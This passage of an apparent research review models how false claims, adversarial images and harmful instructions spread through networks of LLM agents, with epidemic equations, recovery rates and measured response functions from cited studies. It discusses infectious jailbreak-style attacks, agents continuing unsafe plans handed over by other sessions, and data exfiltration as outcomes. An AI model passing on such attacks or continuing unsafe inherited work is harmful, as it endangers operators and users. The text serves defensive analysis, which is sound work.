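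Some of the same researchers have since run a test of this kind on a different system. In *Learning Effective Models from Network Dynamics Data with Multiple Initial Conditions*, Tian, Messenger and colleagues (2026) simulated online engagement and protest among 1,000 individuals, without language models, and used software to find equations that matched the results. They then tried the equations on runs that began with different fractions of engaged individuals. Equations learned from one starting fraction gave unusable output, such as values outside the range from 0 to 1 or a flat curve, in 59% of tests. This fell to about 2% when the equations were learned from three starting fractions.

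That software could choose among many possible terms, so it had far more room for error than an equation with a fixed form. The test would be easy to repeat with LLM agents, however. All of the LLM runs started from a single infected agent, so the rates could be fitted to those runs and then used to forecast new runs that start with 10 or 30 infected agents. Tian, Messenger and colleagues describe the earlier LLM work as an initial step towards estimating such parameters.

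Tian, Brantingham and Rodríguez (2025) had already encountered the mean-field equation's bias on sparse networks in *Modelling the spillover from online engagement to offline protest*. In their simulations with five neighbours per individual, an equation of this type predicted too early a peak in engagement, and enlarging the network did not reduce the error. An alternative that also tracked pairs of neighbours was more accurate.

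In the 2025 results, the more elaborate approximations were no more accurate than the simple one on two real-world networks. A researcher who doesn't know a network's structure in detail may gain little by modelling more of it.

### What the software decided in advance

The software made infection permanent, required a separate decision for each infected neighbour, and passed on the news text unchanged. If each decision depended only on the agent's traits and the news content, the agents were following an SI model in rounds, with a separate adoption probability for each combination of persona and report.

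The software rules could have been different. Li and colleagues let each agent forward a story only once. An agent that declined passed it to no one, so the story did not spread at all if the first agent declined. They left those runs out of their analysis, but the runs show that an item can fail to spread beyond its source with the same language model and similar personas, which cannot happen in the SI model. Asking agents about each infected neighbour separately also prevented them from responding to how many neighbours agreed, an effect that Baumann and Starnini measured.

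Even under Tian and colleagues' rules, the reduction to two rates could have failed. Two groups would have fitted poorly if the 32 personas had been spread evenly between never sharing and always sharing. The reports might also have differed too much for a single pair of rates to suit them all. Neither problem was large enough to spoil the fit to the average curve. The study therefore shows that two numbers can summarize the 32 personas and ten reports when the software enforces the SI rules.

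A simulation that imposed fewer of the rules partly supports the view. Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents*, placed 24 agents, one of them panicking, in a virtual building and let the others react to what they saw and heard. Each agent had Big Five traits, a short memory and a written summary of the crowd around it. No rule transferred alarm from one agent to another, and agents could calm down again.

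Durupinar fitted the alarmed fraction I with an epidemic model in which new cases arise at rate βI^h(1 − I). If h is 1, each calm agent's chance of becoming alarmed is proportional to the alarmed fraction, as expected when exposures act independently. If h is well above 1, alarm needs a critical mass to spread. The estimated h was close to 1, and letting it vary did not improve the fit over fixing it at 1. This is better evidence for independent exposures than Tian and colleagues' fit, because each agent saw the whole crowd and could have waited for several others to panic.

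This is still modest evidence, because an RMSE of 0.076 leaves room for other explanations and the agents were also reacting to the emergency itself, so not all of the alarm was contagious. The result also counts against permanent infection. The alarmed fraction rose from 5% to 47% within 20 seconds and then fell to about 22%, and no SI model can produce a decline, whatever its rates.

### Refitting the rates for another model

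Tian and colleagues used a language model that is three years old. They reply that their framework should suit a broad range of LLMs, which is a reasonable defence of the method. Fitting the two rates takes little effort, and an operator who switches to a new model could run a trial and fit them again.

Refitting the rates for a new model requires data from an outbreak on that model, so the equation can't predict the first one. The operator may also have to regroup the personas. Durupinar compared four language models and found that the strength of personality's effect on an agent's reaction varied by model, which affected whether alarm spread at all. If personas had little effect on a model's behavior, the two rates would be nearly equal and the second would be unnecessary. If neuroticism had the most effect, groups based on the sharing habits of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 would mix fast and slow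 adopters.

### News reports, false claims and harmful instructions

The items in the study were reports of real events, and an agent counted as infected if it chose to share one. The study included no false claims or harmful instructions, so applying the two rates to them requires further argument.

The argument is easier to make for false claims. Li and colleagues used fake news, and openness and extraversion again increased sharing. But an agent can share a story without asserting it. Li and colleagues asked agents to comment on stories they forwarded, hoping this would make them more critical. It did not significantly reduce the spread. One agent passed on a story about a politician, called it alarming if true, and asked its friends whether they thought it was accurate. A count of shares would include this agent among the infected. Rates fitted to shares may therefore give a fair estimate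 of how many agents receive a false claim but overestimate how many come to treat it as true.

Personality may not be the right way to group agents for harmful instructions. Neither study gives evidence that openness determines whether an agent will send a customer list to an outside address. Safety training might bring the rate close to zero for nearly every persona. Or a well-designed attack might work equally well on all of them, in which case a single rate would be enough. Receptive and reluctant agents might still exist, but they could differ in their tools or their instructions about untrusted text.

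Li and colleagues also tested the effect of debunking a story during a run. Once a tenth of the agents had received the story, the software began telling agents it was false as they decided whether to forward it. Compared with runs without this intervention, the reduction in the number of agents forwarding the story was significant on random networks and on networks made of tight clusters, but not on networks with a few very well-connected agents. The personas were the same before and after the announcement, so a rate that depends only on persona would not have reflected the change.

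## The view that correction and recovery must be modelled

An agent that learns a story is false may stop passing it on, as some agents did in Li and colleagues' debunking test. The SI model leaves this out, and several research groups argue that this makes it unreliable for predicting whether an item will spread at all, which is likely to be an operator's first question.

### Recovery by forgetting

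*Agent Smith* already included recovery in February 2024. In each round of the simulation, half the agents, chosen at random, showed an image to a partner in the other half and asked a question about it. An agent carrying the adversarial image infected its partner with probability β, and every infected agent recovered with probability γ. An infected agent is the one asking half the time, and its partner is uninfected with probability 1 − E, where E is again the infected fraction. Gu and colleagues therefore wrote

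dE/dt = βE(1 − E)/2 − γE

Homogeneous mixing is a reasonable assumption here because every agent gets a new random partner in every round. If β is greater than 2γ, the infected fraction approaches 1 − 2γ/β from any starting point. Otherwise it falls to zero. With β at 0.8 and γ at 0.1, the infected fraction settles at 75%, although individual agents keep recovering and catching the item again. Raising γ to 0.4 ends the outbreak. The SI model is the special case in which γ is zero.

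Each agent in this simulation kept its latest images in an album of fixed size and recovered once newer images pushed the adversarial one out, so agents with smaller albums recovered faster. In one set of runs with 256 agents, cutting the album from ten images to two lowered the infected fraction after 16 rounds from 89% to 56%. The attack still reached 90% of the agents, but took about 23 rounds instead of 17.

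Gu and colleagues left open how a defender could push β below 2γ. In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a correction that spreads by the same route as the attack. A few agents under the defender's control detect the adversarial image and produce a harmless one that ranks above it when an agent searches its album. Other agents then pick the harmless image and pass it on. Wu, Zhang and colleagues proved that infection falls to zero if the harmless image converts infected agents faster than the adversarial image converts cured ones.

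In one test, four of 128 agents belonged to the defender. By round 32, 91% of all agents had been infected at some point, but by round 50 only 3% were still infected, compared with 94% in a run without the cure. A count of agents ever infected can't fall, so an SI curve might fit it well without showing that the outbreak had ended. A constant recovery rate wouldn't describe these runs properly either, because an agent's chance of being cured depended on how many others already carried the cure.

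### Four states instead of two

For false claims, Niu and colleagues replace the two states of the SI model with four: susceptible, exposed, infected and corrected.

- A susceptible agent becomes exposed when an infected neighbour sends it the claim, which happens at rate c on each link.
- An exposed agent adopts the claim at rate σ or rejects it at rate ρ. Adoption makes it infected and rejection makes it corrected.
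- An infected agent becomes corrected at rate γ.
- A susceptible agent may also check the facts before anyone sends it the claim, at rate v, and become corrected that way.
- A corrected agent loses its correction at rate ω and is susceptible again.

If the supplier's email later dropped out of the billing agent's context, for example, that agent would go from corrected back to susceptible.

The reproduction number R is the average number of agents that one infected agent goes on to infect. An infected agent stays infected for an average time of 1/γ, so it sends the claim across each of its k links c/γ times. At the start of an outbreak a share ω/(v + ω) of the agents is susceptible, and the rest hold a correction from checking in advance. An exposed agent adopts before it rejects with probability σ/(σ + ρ). Let q be the product of that share and that probability, which makes it the chance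 that one exposure produces a new infected agent. Then

R = q·k·c/γ

In these equations, the claim dies out when this number is below 1 and spreads when it is above 1. The formula also separates three ways of fighting a false claim. Checking in advance reduces the susceptible share, rejection reduces the chance of adoption, and correcting infected agents shortens the time they can spread the claim.

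This is a mean-field result, with the same weakness as the mean-field equation for the SI model. It counts the link back to the agent that passed on the claim, and it treats two exposures of the same neighbour as if they could infect two agents. On a random regular graph, only k − 1 links lead to new agents, and the probability that a link carries at least one exposure before the sender is corrected is c/(c + γ). If no agent checks in advance and corrections last, a better estimate is q(k − 1)c/(c + γ). For agents with five neighbours and an average of one exposure per link, this gives 2q, where the mean-field formula gives 5q. A claim would then need a q above 0.5, rather than 0.2, to keep spreading.

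### More links or more messages

Whether extra links raise R depends on what happens to the number of messages. An agent that sends every update to all its neighbours produces more exposures when it gains a neighbour. Niu and colleagues call this fixed exposure per link, and R then grows in proportion to k. An agent that can send only ten messages per task has to divide them among its neighbours. If its whole infectious period allows b exposures in total, each link gets b/k of them, and

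R = q·k·(b/k) = qb

The number of neighbours cancels out, and Niu and colleagues proved that this holds on any network where every agent can send to at least one other. The SI model with a fixed τ keeps exposure per link constant, so it would overstate the danger of a denser network whose agents can send only a limited number of messages.

The cancellation is less complete on sparse networks. With the better estimate above and a budget of 1.8 exposures, R is 0.47q for agents with two neighbours and 1.64q for agents with 30, while the mean-field value is 1.8q for both. R is higher with more neighbours because fewer messages go to agents that have already heard the claim.

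Operators add links because agents that compare answers can outvote a mistaken agent. Niu and colleagues consider 32 agents that each have a 65% chance of being right and adopt the majority answer among their own and their neighbours'. Each agent needs at least 16 neighbours to reach 90% accuracy. If each link carries 0.12 exposures during an infectious period and q is one third, R stays below 1 only with fewer than 25 neighbours, which leaves a workable range of 16 to 24. If q is two thirds, the limit is 12, and no number of neighbours meets both requirements. The calculation assumes that agents make independent mistakes, so agents running on the same language model would probably gain less from voting.

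In a network of 32 agents, the threshold is not sharp. Niu and colleagues simulated their equations as a random process, without language models, and counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents became infected. With q at one third and fixed exposure per link, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs when R was 0.64 and in 19.6% when it was 1.2, so a single seed usually failed to cause an outbreak even above the threshold. With a fixed budget and R held at 1.2, the outbreak probability still varied between 15.8% and 28.2% with the number of neighbours.

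### Six agents running on grok-4.3

Niu and colleagues also ran an experiment with grok-4.3, a language model from xAI. Six agents answered 36 invented questions with two possible answers each. The agents formed a ring with two neighbours each, a denser network with four, or a complete network in which every agent was linked to all the others. The software planted the false answer in one agent. An agent that received the false answer saw a reliability score of 0.80 for its neighbour's report and a score between 0.74 and 0.90 for its own private source, which was correct. It could give the false answer, give the correct one or say it was unsure. Only agents that gave the false answer passed it on.

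| Neighbours per agent | Agents infected directly by the seed (36 questions) | Adoption per exposed neighbour | Share of the other five agents ever infected (12 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 1.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The results for the seed's direct neighbours match the SI model's prediction for the first step. With one infected agent, each neighbour receives one exposure and adopts with probability p, so the expected number of new infections among k neighbours is kp. Adding links increased the number of exposures but did not change the effect of each one. If agents had responded to the fraction of their neighbours that were infected, each neighbour of the seed would have been less likely to adopt as the network became denser, because one infected agent is half of an agent's neighbours when it has two but a fifth when it has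 five.

However, the experiment's design determined the one-third figure. In all 420 decisions, grok-4.3 trusted whichever source had the higher score. Two of the six private sources scored below 0.80, so two of the six agents adopted the wrong answer, one was unsure and three kept the correct answer. Niu and colleagues rotated the scores so that each appeared equally often in every position, which made average adoption exactly two in six on all three networks. They therefore describe the experiment as a test of instruction-following and make no claim about how readily agents adopt errors without scores.

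For 12 of the questions, the experiment continued until no new agents were infected. On the complete network, the seed exposed all five other agents at once and a third of them became infected, after which the spread stopped. In an SI model with p at one third, the infected agents would have kept exposing the others until all six were infected. The software asked each agent only once, at its first exposure, so the cascades can't show whether repeated exposure would have infected the rest.

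They do contain a small test of simultaneous exposures. The two agents that gave in sat next to each other, an arrangement that reproduces every average in the table and the total of 420 decisions. So on the network where each agent had four neighbours, the last agent to be reached saw two false reports at once in four of the 12 questions, and it did not adopt the false claim in any of them. The second report added nothing because the agents compared individual scores instead of combining them.

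On the ring, agents that resisted the claim also protected others. In four of the 12 questions, the false answer never reached either of the two agents that would have given in, because their neighbours had refused to pass it on. This is why only 20% of the agents other than the seed were infected on the ring, compared with 33% on the denser networks.

The cascades don't prove that a model needs a corrected state, because a two-rate SI model also reproduces them if one group adopts at the first exposure and the other never adopts. To tell correction from fixed resistance, experimenters would have to question the same agents again once they could no longer see the evidence that protected them.

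### One chance per contact

Spread can die out even if no agent ever changes its mind. Many agents send a message once and move on to other work. Suppose an infected agent exposes each of its neighbours once, each exposure succeeds with probability p, and the agent then falls silent. Every infected agent except the seed has k − 1 neighbours that did not infect it, so R is p(k − 1) and the threshold is

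p(k − 1) = 1

If each agent has five neighbours and each contact gets only one chance to pass an item on, the adoption probability must exceed 25% for the item to spread widely. An item with a 20% adoption probability therefore dies out, although it would eventually infect every agent in the SI model.

Newman, in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, showed how to calculate the size of such an outbreak using bond percolation. Each link is open with probability p, and the outbreak is the set of agents that can be reached from the seed along open links. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) notes that the resulting threshold is exact on networks without short loops.

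For a k-regular graph, let w be the probability that a given link does not connect an agent to the large outbreak. Either the link is closed, or it is open but none of the k − 1 other links of the agent at its far end leads to the outbreak. Hence

w = 1 − p + p·w^(k−1)

An agent escapes infection only if all k of its links fail to infect it, so the final infected fraction is 1 − w^k. With k = 5 and p = 1/3, the equation gives w = 0.811, and a large outbreak reaches 65% of the agents, whereas the SI model predicts 100%. The chance that a single seed starts a large outbreak is also 65%, so about a third of runs would stop early, and the average over all runs would level off near 42%.

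Close to the threshold, small errors in p greatly change the predicted size of an outbreak. With five neighbours per agent, a large outbreak reaches 47% of the agents if p is 0.30 and 95% if it is 0.50. The corresponding values of R are 1.2 and 2, close to the early values of 1.3 to 2.1 that *Share-Borne AI Virus* measured.

The calculation treats each exposure as a fresh draw. The agents in the grok-4.3 experiment behaved differently, because the same two would have given in to any neighbour and the others to none. If a third of the agents on a large network always adopt and the rest never do, the threshold stays where it was, but only agents of the willing third can be infected, and the outbreak reaches 65% of them, or 22% of the network. With five neighbours, the same measured adoption of one third therefore supports three very different forecasts:

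| What the one third describes | Threshold | Share infected in a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Every exposure, repeated each round (SI model) | None | 100% |
| The only exposure on each link | One in four | 65% |
| The share of agents that always adopt | One in four | 22% |

Recovery after a limited time falls between the first two rows. If an infected agent repeats the item for n rounds and then stops, the chance that a link transmits it is 1 − (1 − p)^n, and Newman's method applies with this number in place of p. An item with an adoption probability of 5% must then be repeated for at least six rounds to spread widely among agents with five neighbours. Whether infected agents keep repeating an item can therefore affect its spread as much as how persuasive they are.

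### The evidence for a recovery rate

Wu and colleagues, in their paper on collective loss of control, apply the same reasoning to harmful instructions. A session, meaning one agent's run of work on a task, is susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered. It can also become infected without any contact, when an agent comes up with an unsafe plan by itself. If this happened once in every 10,000 decisions, there would be a 63% chance of at least one such case in 10,000 independent decisions. The reproduction number determines what follows. In the simplest version it is

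R = dq

where d is the average number of times an infected session hands its work to another before it recovers, and q is the chance that the recipient continues the unsafe plan. Below 1, a single case leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) infected sessions, counting itself, so an R of 0.8 gives five. Preventing agents from inventing unsafe plans makes outbreaks rarer but does nothing to R.

Their experiments give a rough idea of q. If q equalled the 40–95% rate of harm among agents that inherited unsafe work, an outbreak would need about 1 to 2.5 handovers per infected session. There is much less evidence about the recovery term. Wu and colleagues state that contact and recovery rates still have to be measured in experiments with many connected agents. Their model also counts sessions that an operator has isolated or reset as "recovered", so the recovery rate would partly reflect the operator's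 monitoring rather than the agents.

Not every harmless outcome is a recovery. In a further test, Wu and colleagues gave two language models unsafe work that had been cut off partway. DeepSeek V4 Flash caused no harm in 60 attempts, but it never completed the task safely. It timed out in 22 attempts and ended the other 38 without a resolution. GLM-5.3-Flash finished safely in 14 of 60 attempts and caused harm in six. Even those 14 cases show resistance at exposure rather than recovery, because the agent declined to continue somebody else's plan and did not have to abandon one it had already adopted.

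Other studies assume a recovery rate. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) runs both an SI model and a version with recovery on a network of LLM agents, and sets the recovery probability to 10% per step by default. At the study's infection probability of 45%, an infected agent would transmit across 89% of its links before recovering, so the infection should usually reach similar numbers of agents in both versions. *AgentWorm* (2026) assumes that people or automated tools clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle.

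The clearest observation of recovery comes from Durupinar's simulated evacuation, where alarm fell after its peak. A model in which calmed agents could be alarmed again fitted the curve better than one in which they became immune, with an error of 0.076 against 0.128. However, alarm fell as the crowd reached a safe assembly area, so the agents were responding to better circumstances at least as much as to one another. A change of surroundings would not correct a false claim such as a wrong delivery date.

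Correction may also fail to stop transmission. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had four language models write articles over five rounds from a mix of accurate and inaccurate sources. In some runs the models also received articles from the previous round, and in others they received more outside material instead. By the last round, feeding articles back had raised the share containing the complete false claim by 7.29 percentage points but lowered the share endorsing it by 8.33 points. A model could attribute a false claim to "some reports" and still pass every detail of it to the next model.

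Niu and colleagues assume that only agents presenting a claim as true pass it on, which would exclude these articles. The outside material kept repeating the claim, so it is uncertain how much the articles themselves sustained it. When Liu removed the false details from the returned articles, the models kept reproducing the claim about as often.

### When recovery is too slow to matter

Defenders of the SI model can accept all of this and still leave recovery out, because a slow process has little effect over a short run. Tian and colleagues followed their agents for 15 rounds. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fitted an equation with a decay term to errors spreading in small agent networks and obtained decay rates between 0 and 0.025 per round.

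On a random regular graph, recovery at rate γ lowers the early growth rate from (k − 2)τ to (k − 2)τ − γ. If we take the rates that Tian and colleagues fitted at face value and add an illustrative γ of 0.025, early growth slows by about 3% in a network of only receptive agents, with τ at 0.285 and five neighbours per agent. An operator would not notice this difference among the random delays after a single seed.

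Recovery matters more in a network of reluctant agents, where τ was 0.0127. It cuts the early growth rate by about two thirds, from 0.038 to 0.013 per round, and raising γ to 0.04 would make the item die out. A recovery rate that barely slows an item agents adopt readily can therefore determine whether an item they mostly resist spreads at all. Operators hope that harmful instructions are among the items agents resist.

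The SI model's omission of recovery also matters more over longer periods. At a recovery rate of 2.5% per round, about 31% of the agents infected at the start would drop the item at least once within 15 rounds, and 92% would within 100. A model that is adequate for a short experiment could be badly wrong about agents that share a workspace for months.

Some harms, however, depend on how many agents are ever infected. An agent that has sent a customer list to an outside address can't undo this by recovering. Well above the threshold, nearly every agent is infected at least once even if agents can recover, so the SI model gives a fair estimate of the damage. The estimate is poor for a false claim that agents can still correct before anybody acts on it.

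Tian and colleagues' data don't show how fast their agents would recover, because the software never asked infected agents whether they still wanted to share the news. An experiment could measure this rate by asking every infected agent again in each round, but the agents would need to remember what they had already shared. Without that memory, the result would mostly measure how consistently the language model answers the same prompt.

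## The view that agents respond to how many neighbours agree

Adding recovery to the SI model changes how long an infected agent exposes its neighbours, but each exposure can still have a fixed chance of success. Baumann and Starnini reject the assumption of a fixed chance. In their measurements, an agent's reaction to one contact's sharing depended on what its other contacts had done. If agents generally behave this way, no link has a transmission rate that is independent of the agent's other neighbours. They still find collective behaviour predictable, but they predict it from how an agent responds to its whole neighbourhood instead of from a rate per link.

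### Response functions

Let f(m,k) be the chance that an agent adopts the item in a single decision when m of its k neighbours are infected. In the SI model run in rounds,

f(m,k) = 1 − (1 − p)^m

for every k. Researchers can check two properties of this function. Uninfected neighbours make no difference, since k does not appear on the right-hand side. And each additional infected neighbour raises the chance of adoption by less than the one before, so a graph of f against m gets steadily flatter. If the graph is S-shaped instead, nearly flat at first and then steep, the exposures reinforce one another.

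Many other models of spread differ from the SI model only in this function, as Gleeson showed in *Binary-state dynamics on complex networks* (2012). In a threshold model, for example, the infection rate is zero until m reaches a set number, then jumps. The SI model is also unusually easy to solve. Gleeson proved that when infection is permanent and the rate rises linearly with m, equations that follow pairs of neighbours give the same infected fraction as a larger system that groups agents by their number of infected neighbours. Other response functions generally need the larger system.

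### What a single agent does

Baumann and Starnini measured f for mistral:7b, a small language model that anyone can download. They gave the model the post, m and k, and told it to act as a social media user who tries to maximize engagement. The four posts were one-sentence political slogans. For each post, they tested 147 numbers of contacts, from 1 to 155, and every possible number of sharers among them. At 200 queries per combination, this took about two million queries per post.

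The simplest test of the SI model uses agents with only one contact that is sharing. Under the model, their chance of adoption should not depend on how many silent contacts they have.

| Post | One of two contacts shares | One of three contacts shares |
|---|---|---|
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| "The police should be defunded." | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| "Migration must be limited." | 0.41 | 0.20 |
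| "Migration must be stopped." | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Adding one silent contact cut the chance of sharing the post about the police by two thirds. The standard error of each figure is at most 0.035, so noise does not explain the drop.

The agents also showed reinforcement. An agent with two contacts shared the call to stop migration 4% of the time when one of them had shared it. For all four posts, the measured chance was close to 100% when every contact had shared. If exposures were independent, a second sharing contact would have raised the 4% to only about 8%. Pooling posts that differ in appeal can make reinforcement appear where there is none, but Baumann and Starnini measured each post separately.

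Sharing also depended on more than the fraction of an agent's contacts that had shared. An agent shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. If exposures acted independently, a rate of at most 1% after two would imply a rate of at most about 10% after twenty.

Agents with more contacts needed more sharers among them, but a smaller fraction, so the response lay between a rule based on the number of sharers and one based on their fraction. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share when about six or seven of them had shared. This threshold was between 9 and 15 sharers for an agent with 50 contacts, and between 12 and 18 for one with 152.

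### From single decisions to a cascade

In Baumann and Starnini's simulations, a randomly chosen fraction of the agents shared the post at the start. Each of the other agents decided whether to share it only when more of its contacts had done so. An agent that declined decided again when another contact shared the post, and agents that shared it kept sharing it. A cascade ended when a round produced no new sharers.

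To predict the final size, they first worked out the chance that an agent has shared by the time m of its contacts have. The agent has had one decision at each level from 1 to m, and it is still silent only if it declined every time. The cumulative response is therefore

F(m,k) = 1 − [1 − f(1,k)]·[1 − f(2,k)]·…·[1 − f(m,k)]

As an invented example, suppose an agent with five neighbours that has not yet adopted has a 1% chance of adopting when its first neighbour becomes infected, 20% when the second does, 80% when the third does, and 95% when the fourth or fifth does. The probability that it has adopted after three neighbours are infected is 1 − 0.99 × 0.80 × 0.20, or 84%, regardless of the order in which those neighbours adopted. If each new sharer instead gave the agent the same independent chance p of adopting, F would be 1 − (1 − p)^m, and the cascade would follow the percolation calculation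 for agents that get one chance per contact.

The second step takes the network into account. Let r be the fraction of agents infected at the start, and y the probability that a random link leads to an agent that becomes infected without help from the agent at the near end. On a network where everyone has k neighbours, the far agent has k − 1 others, each infected with probability y. Averaging F over the number of them that are infected gives

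y = r + (1 − r)·Σ C(k−1, m)·y^m·(1 − y)^(k−1−m)·F(m,k)

where m runs from 0 to k − 1 and C(k−1, m) is the number of ways to choose m neighbours from k − 1. The smallest solution is the relevant one, because the cascade grows from the seeds and stops at the first level that sustains itself. A final average over all k neighbours converts y into the infected fraction. On networks with unequal degrees, the calculation also averages over k, and it gives well-connected agents more weight because more links lead to them.

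With the invented numbers above and five neighbours per agent, the share of agents that end up infected in the equation depends sharply on the share that start infected. If 10% of the agents start infected, 13% end up infected. Starting from 20% gives 38%, and starting from 25% gives more than 99%.

To check the predictions, Baumann and Starnini ran 100 full simulations for each combination of post, network and seed fraction. They used two random networks, with averages of two and five contacts per agent, and a third network with a few hubs of up to 155 contacts. The predictions from the measured responses closely matched the final cascade sizes, including the seed fraction at which a cascade suddenly became large. With an average of five contacts, this tipping point was about 6% for the gun post and 21% for the call to stop migration. The posts about defunding the police and limiting migration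 spread slightly earlier than predicted.

This agreement was expected for agents without memory, but it shows that the method of calculating cascades from single decisions works. The remaining task is to get the response function right.

For a very small seed, only f(1,k) matters, because few agents have two infected neighbours at first. On a large k-regular network, an item can take off from a few seeds only if (k − 1)·f(1,k) exceeds 1. The corresponding number on the network averaging two contacts was 0.79 for the gun post and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the others. Accordingly, the gun post reached 73% of the agents when only about 1.6% were seeded, while the reach of the other three posts grew gradually with the number of seeds.

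### What a regular network hides

Measuring f for every number of contacts takes many measurements, so Baumann and Starnini repeated the prediction with a single curve, which averaged the responses across all the degrees in a network and depended only on the fraction of contacts that had shared.

The shortcut caused no error on a regular network, where every agent had seven contacts, because there was only one degree to average over. Moving links so that some agents gained contacts and others lost them, while the average stayed at seven, increased the error for every post. On the most uneven of these networks, the predicted final size was wrong by an average of 17 to 30 percentage points across the seed fractions tested.

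In the network with hubs, 71% of the agents had between three and five contacts, but the average gave every degree (number of contacts) equal weight. Agents with ten or more contacts therefore made up 94% of the weight, though they were only 11% of the population. These agents start sharing when a smaller fraction of their contacts share, so the averaged curve overestimated how easily agents are persuaded. It predicted that seeds of 1% or less would start a large cascade, when the true figure was between 4% and 13%. Weighting each degree by how many agents had it reduced the error but didn't remove it.

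The error can also go the other way, so no general correction factor is available. On the network where agents had two contacts on average, the averaged curve predicted a 45% chance that an agent would share the gun post when a third of its contacts had shared it. The measured chance for an agent with three contacts was 82%, and the averaged curve failed to predict a cascade that reached most of the population.

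Tian and colleagues gave every agent five neighbours, so their experiment could not have revealed any dependence on degree. Their good fit is little evidence about a company where most agents talk to four others and a coordinating agent talks to fifty. An SI model would give the coordinator the same risk from five infected neighbours as an agent whose five neighbours are all infected. If the coordinator behaved like mistral:7b, at least nine of its neighbours would have to share before it was more likely than not to share, while the other agent would almost certainly share.

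A measurement from one large group does not show how agents respond in groups of other sizes. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) found that how strongly LLM agents follow the majority depends on group size, and that beyond a critical size, which varies by model, a group no longer reaches agreement. Baumann and Starnini applied the response of an agent with 155 contacts to everyone in their networks, a shortcut that failed even on regular networks. Every network tipped from the smallest seed they tried when they matched agents by the fraction of contacts sharing the item, but the item hardly spread when they matched them by the number.

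### Many seeds and one seed

A model of spread on a regular network can safely ignore degree, but not the number of agreeing neighbours. The agents with the invented responses of 1%, 20%, 80%, 95% and 95% illustrate this. This time the software asks every susceptible agent with an infected neighbour again in each round, as Tian and colleagues' software did, so only the response function differs from the SI model. A run begins on a large network where each agent has five neighbours and a random 40% of the agents are infected.

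A researcher who fits an SI model to this run would choose an adoption probability of about 0.20 per exposure and get an excellent fit:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that respond to agreement | 40% | 60% | 76% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| SI model with p = 0.20 | 40% | 60% | 77% | 89% | 95% | 98% |

The researcher then uses the fitted model to forecast an outbreak from one seed among 128 agents. The SI model predicts that more than half will be infected by round 9 and about 99% by round 15. But each neighbour of the seed actually has a 1% chance of adopting per round, so after 15 rounds about two agents are infected on average, including the seed.

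The fit failed to carry over because the two runs cover different parts of the response function. When 40% of the network is infected, a susceptible agent has two infected neighbours on average, and many have three. Around a single seed, nearly every exposed agent has only one. A rate fitted to the single-seed run would be too low for the run with many seeds. It would predict that 2% of the susceptible agents adopt in the first round, but 34% do.

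*On percolation in random graphs with given vertex degrees* (Janson, 2008) treats the extreme case, in which an agent is persuaded exactly when three or more of its neighbours are infected. Its formula, which Balogh and Pittel first proved, gives the fraction of agents that must start infected for the infection to reach almost all of a large random regular graph. With five neighbours per agent, that fraction is 27.5%, or about 35 agents out of 128. If only 20% start infected, the spread stops at about 27%.

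Some departures from independence have smaller effects. Dodds and Watts (2004), in *Universal behavior in a generalized model of contagion*, modelled people who meet at random and remember their recent exposures. If two exposures are more than twice as likely to infect someone as one, the outcome can depend on whether the initial outbreak exceeds a critical mass. A model with independent exposures cannot reproduce this, even with a lower chance of infection per contact. If two exposures are at most twice as likely to infect someone as one, a model with independent exposures gives the right kind of behaviour even if its assumption is not exactly true.

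By this test, the SI model could still be a reasonable guide for some items. Agents with three contacts shared the gun post 82% of the time after one contact had shared it, so a second sharer could not double that rate. Among agents with two contacts, sharing of the call to stop migration rose from 4% with one sharer to nearly 100% with two, so a model that treats exposures as independent would be badly misleading. The SI model is most likely to fail on items that agents rarely adopt from a single source. If harmful instructions are among these items, as an operator would hope, an SI rate measured while many agents were already infected would exaggerate the danger from one compromised agent.

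The same response function also means that a test with one seed could reassure an operator too much. A false claim that fails to spread from one agent may spread through the whole network if a quarter of the agents read it in the same document.

### Agents that already hold an opinion

Other language models also respond disproportionately to agreement. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash yes-or-no questions about green energy, mandatory vaccination and responsible AI. They gave the agent a previous answer and told it what percentage of its ten peers disagreed with that answer. The chance that the agent changed its answer followed an S-shaped curve, rising little at low levels of disagreement and steeply at higher ones.

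The tipping point depended on the question and on the direction of the change. On attitude questions about green energy, agents were as likely as not to switch from yes to no when 63% of their peers disagreed, but switching from no to yes took 93%. On questions about values, switching from yes to no took 85% and switching from no to yes took 63%. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, generally switched when only 40–50% of its peers disagreed. Changing the model could therefore move the tipping point a long way, even if the network and the messages stayed the same.

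Mehdizadeh and Hilbert then let 100 agents influence one another's answers to whether they felt positive about green energy because of its financial benefits. For this question, the measured tipping points were 55% disagreement for switching from yes to no and 95% for switching from no to yes. When 80% of the agents began with no, the network reached consensus in every run, on all ten network layouts tested. When 80% began with yes, a fully connected network never reached consensus in ten runs. An agent answering no in that network saw about 80% of its peers disagree, well below the 95% tipping point for switching to yes.

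These results concern changes of opinion in both directions, so neither the SI model nor Baumann and Starnini's one-way cascade describes them directly. They still strengthen the case against a single rate per link, because the first few dissenting peers had the least effect, whereas they would have the most if exposures were independent. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) also reports S-shaped adoption in two small models.

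### Stated counts and separate messages

Reinforcement did not appear in Durupinar's simulated evacuation or in the grok-4.3 experiment by Niu and colleagues, so the task and the instructions may determine whether agents respond to agreement among their neighbours.

Baumann and Starnini's prompt made agreement hard to miss, because it contained little else that could inform the decision. It also described sharing as support, and its instruction to maximize engagement gave the agent a reason to follow the crowd. Tian and colleagues used a separate prompt for each infected neighbour, so the agent couldn't see that the neighbours agreed. An agent at work would more often receive three messages at different times, mixed with other material, and would have to notice that they agreed. The two studies don't contradict each other, because each presented the neighbours in a way that favoured the kind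 of response it modelled.

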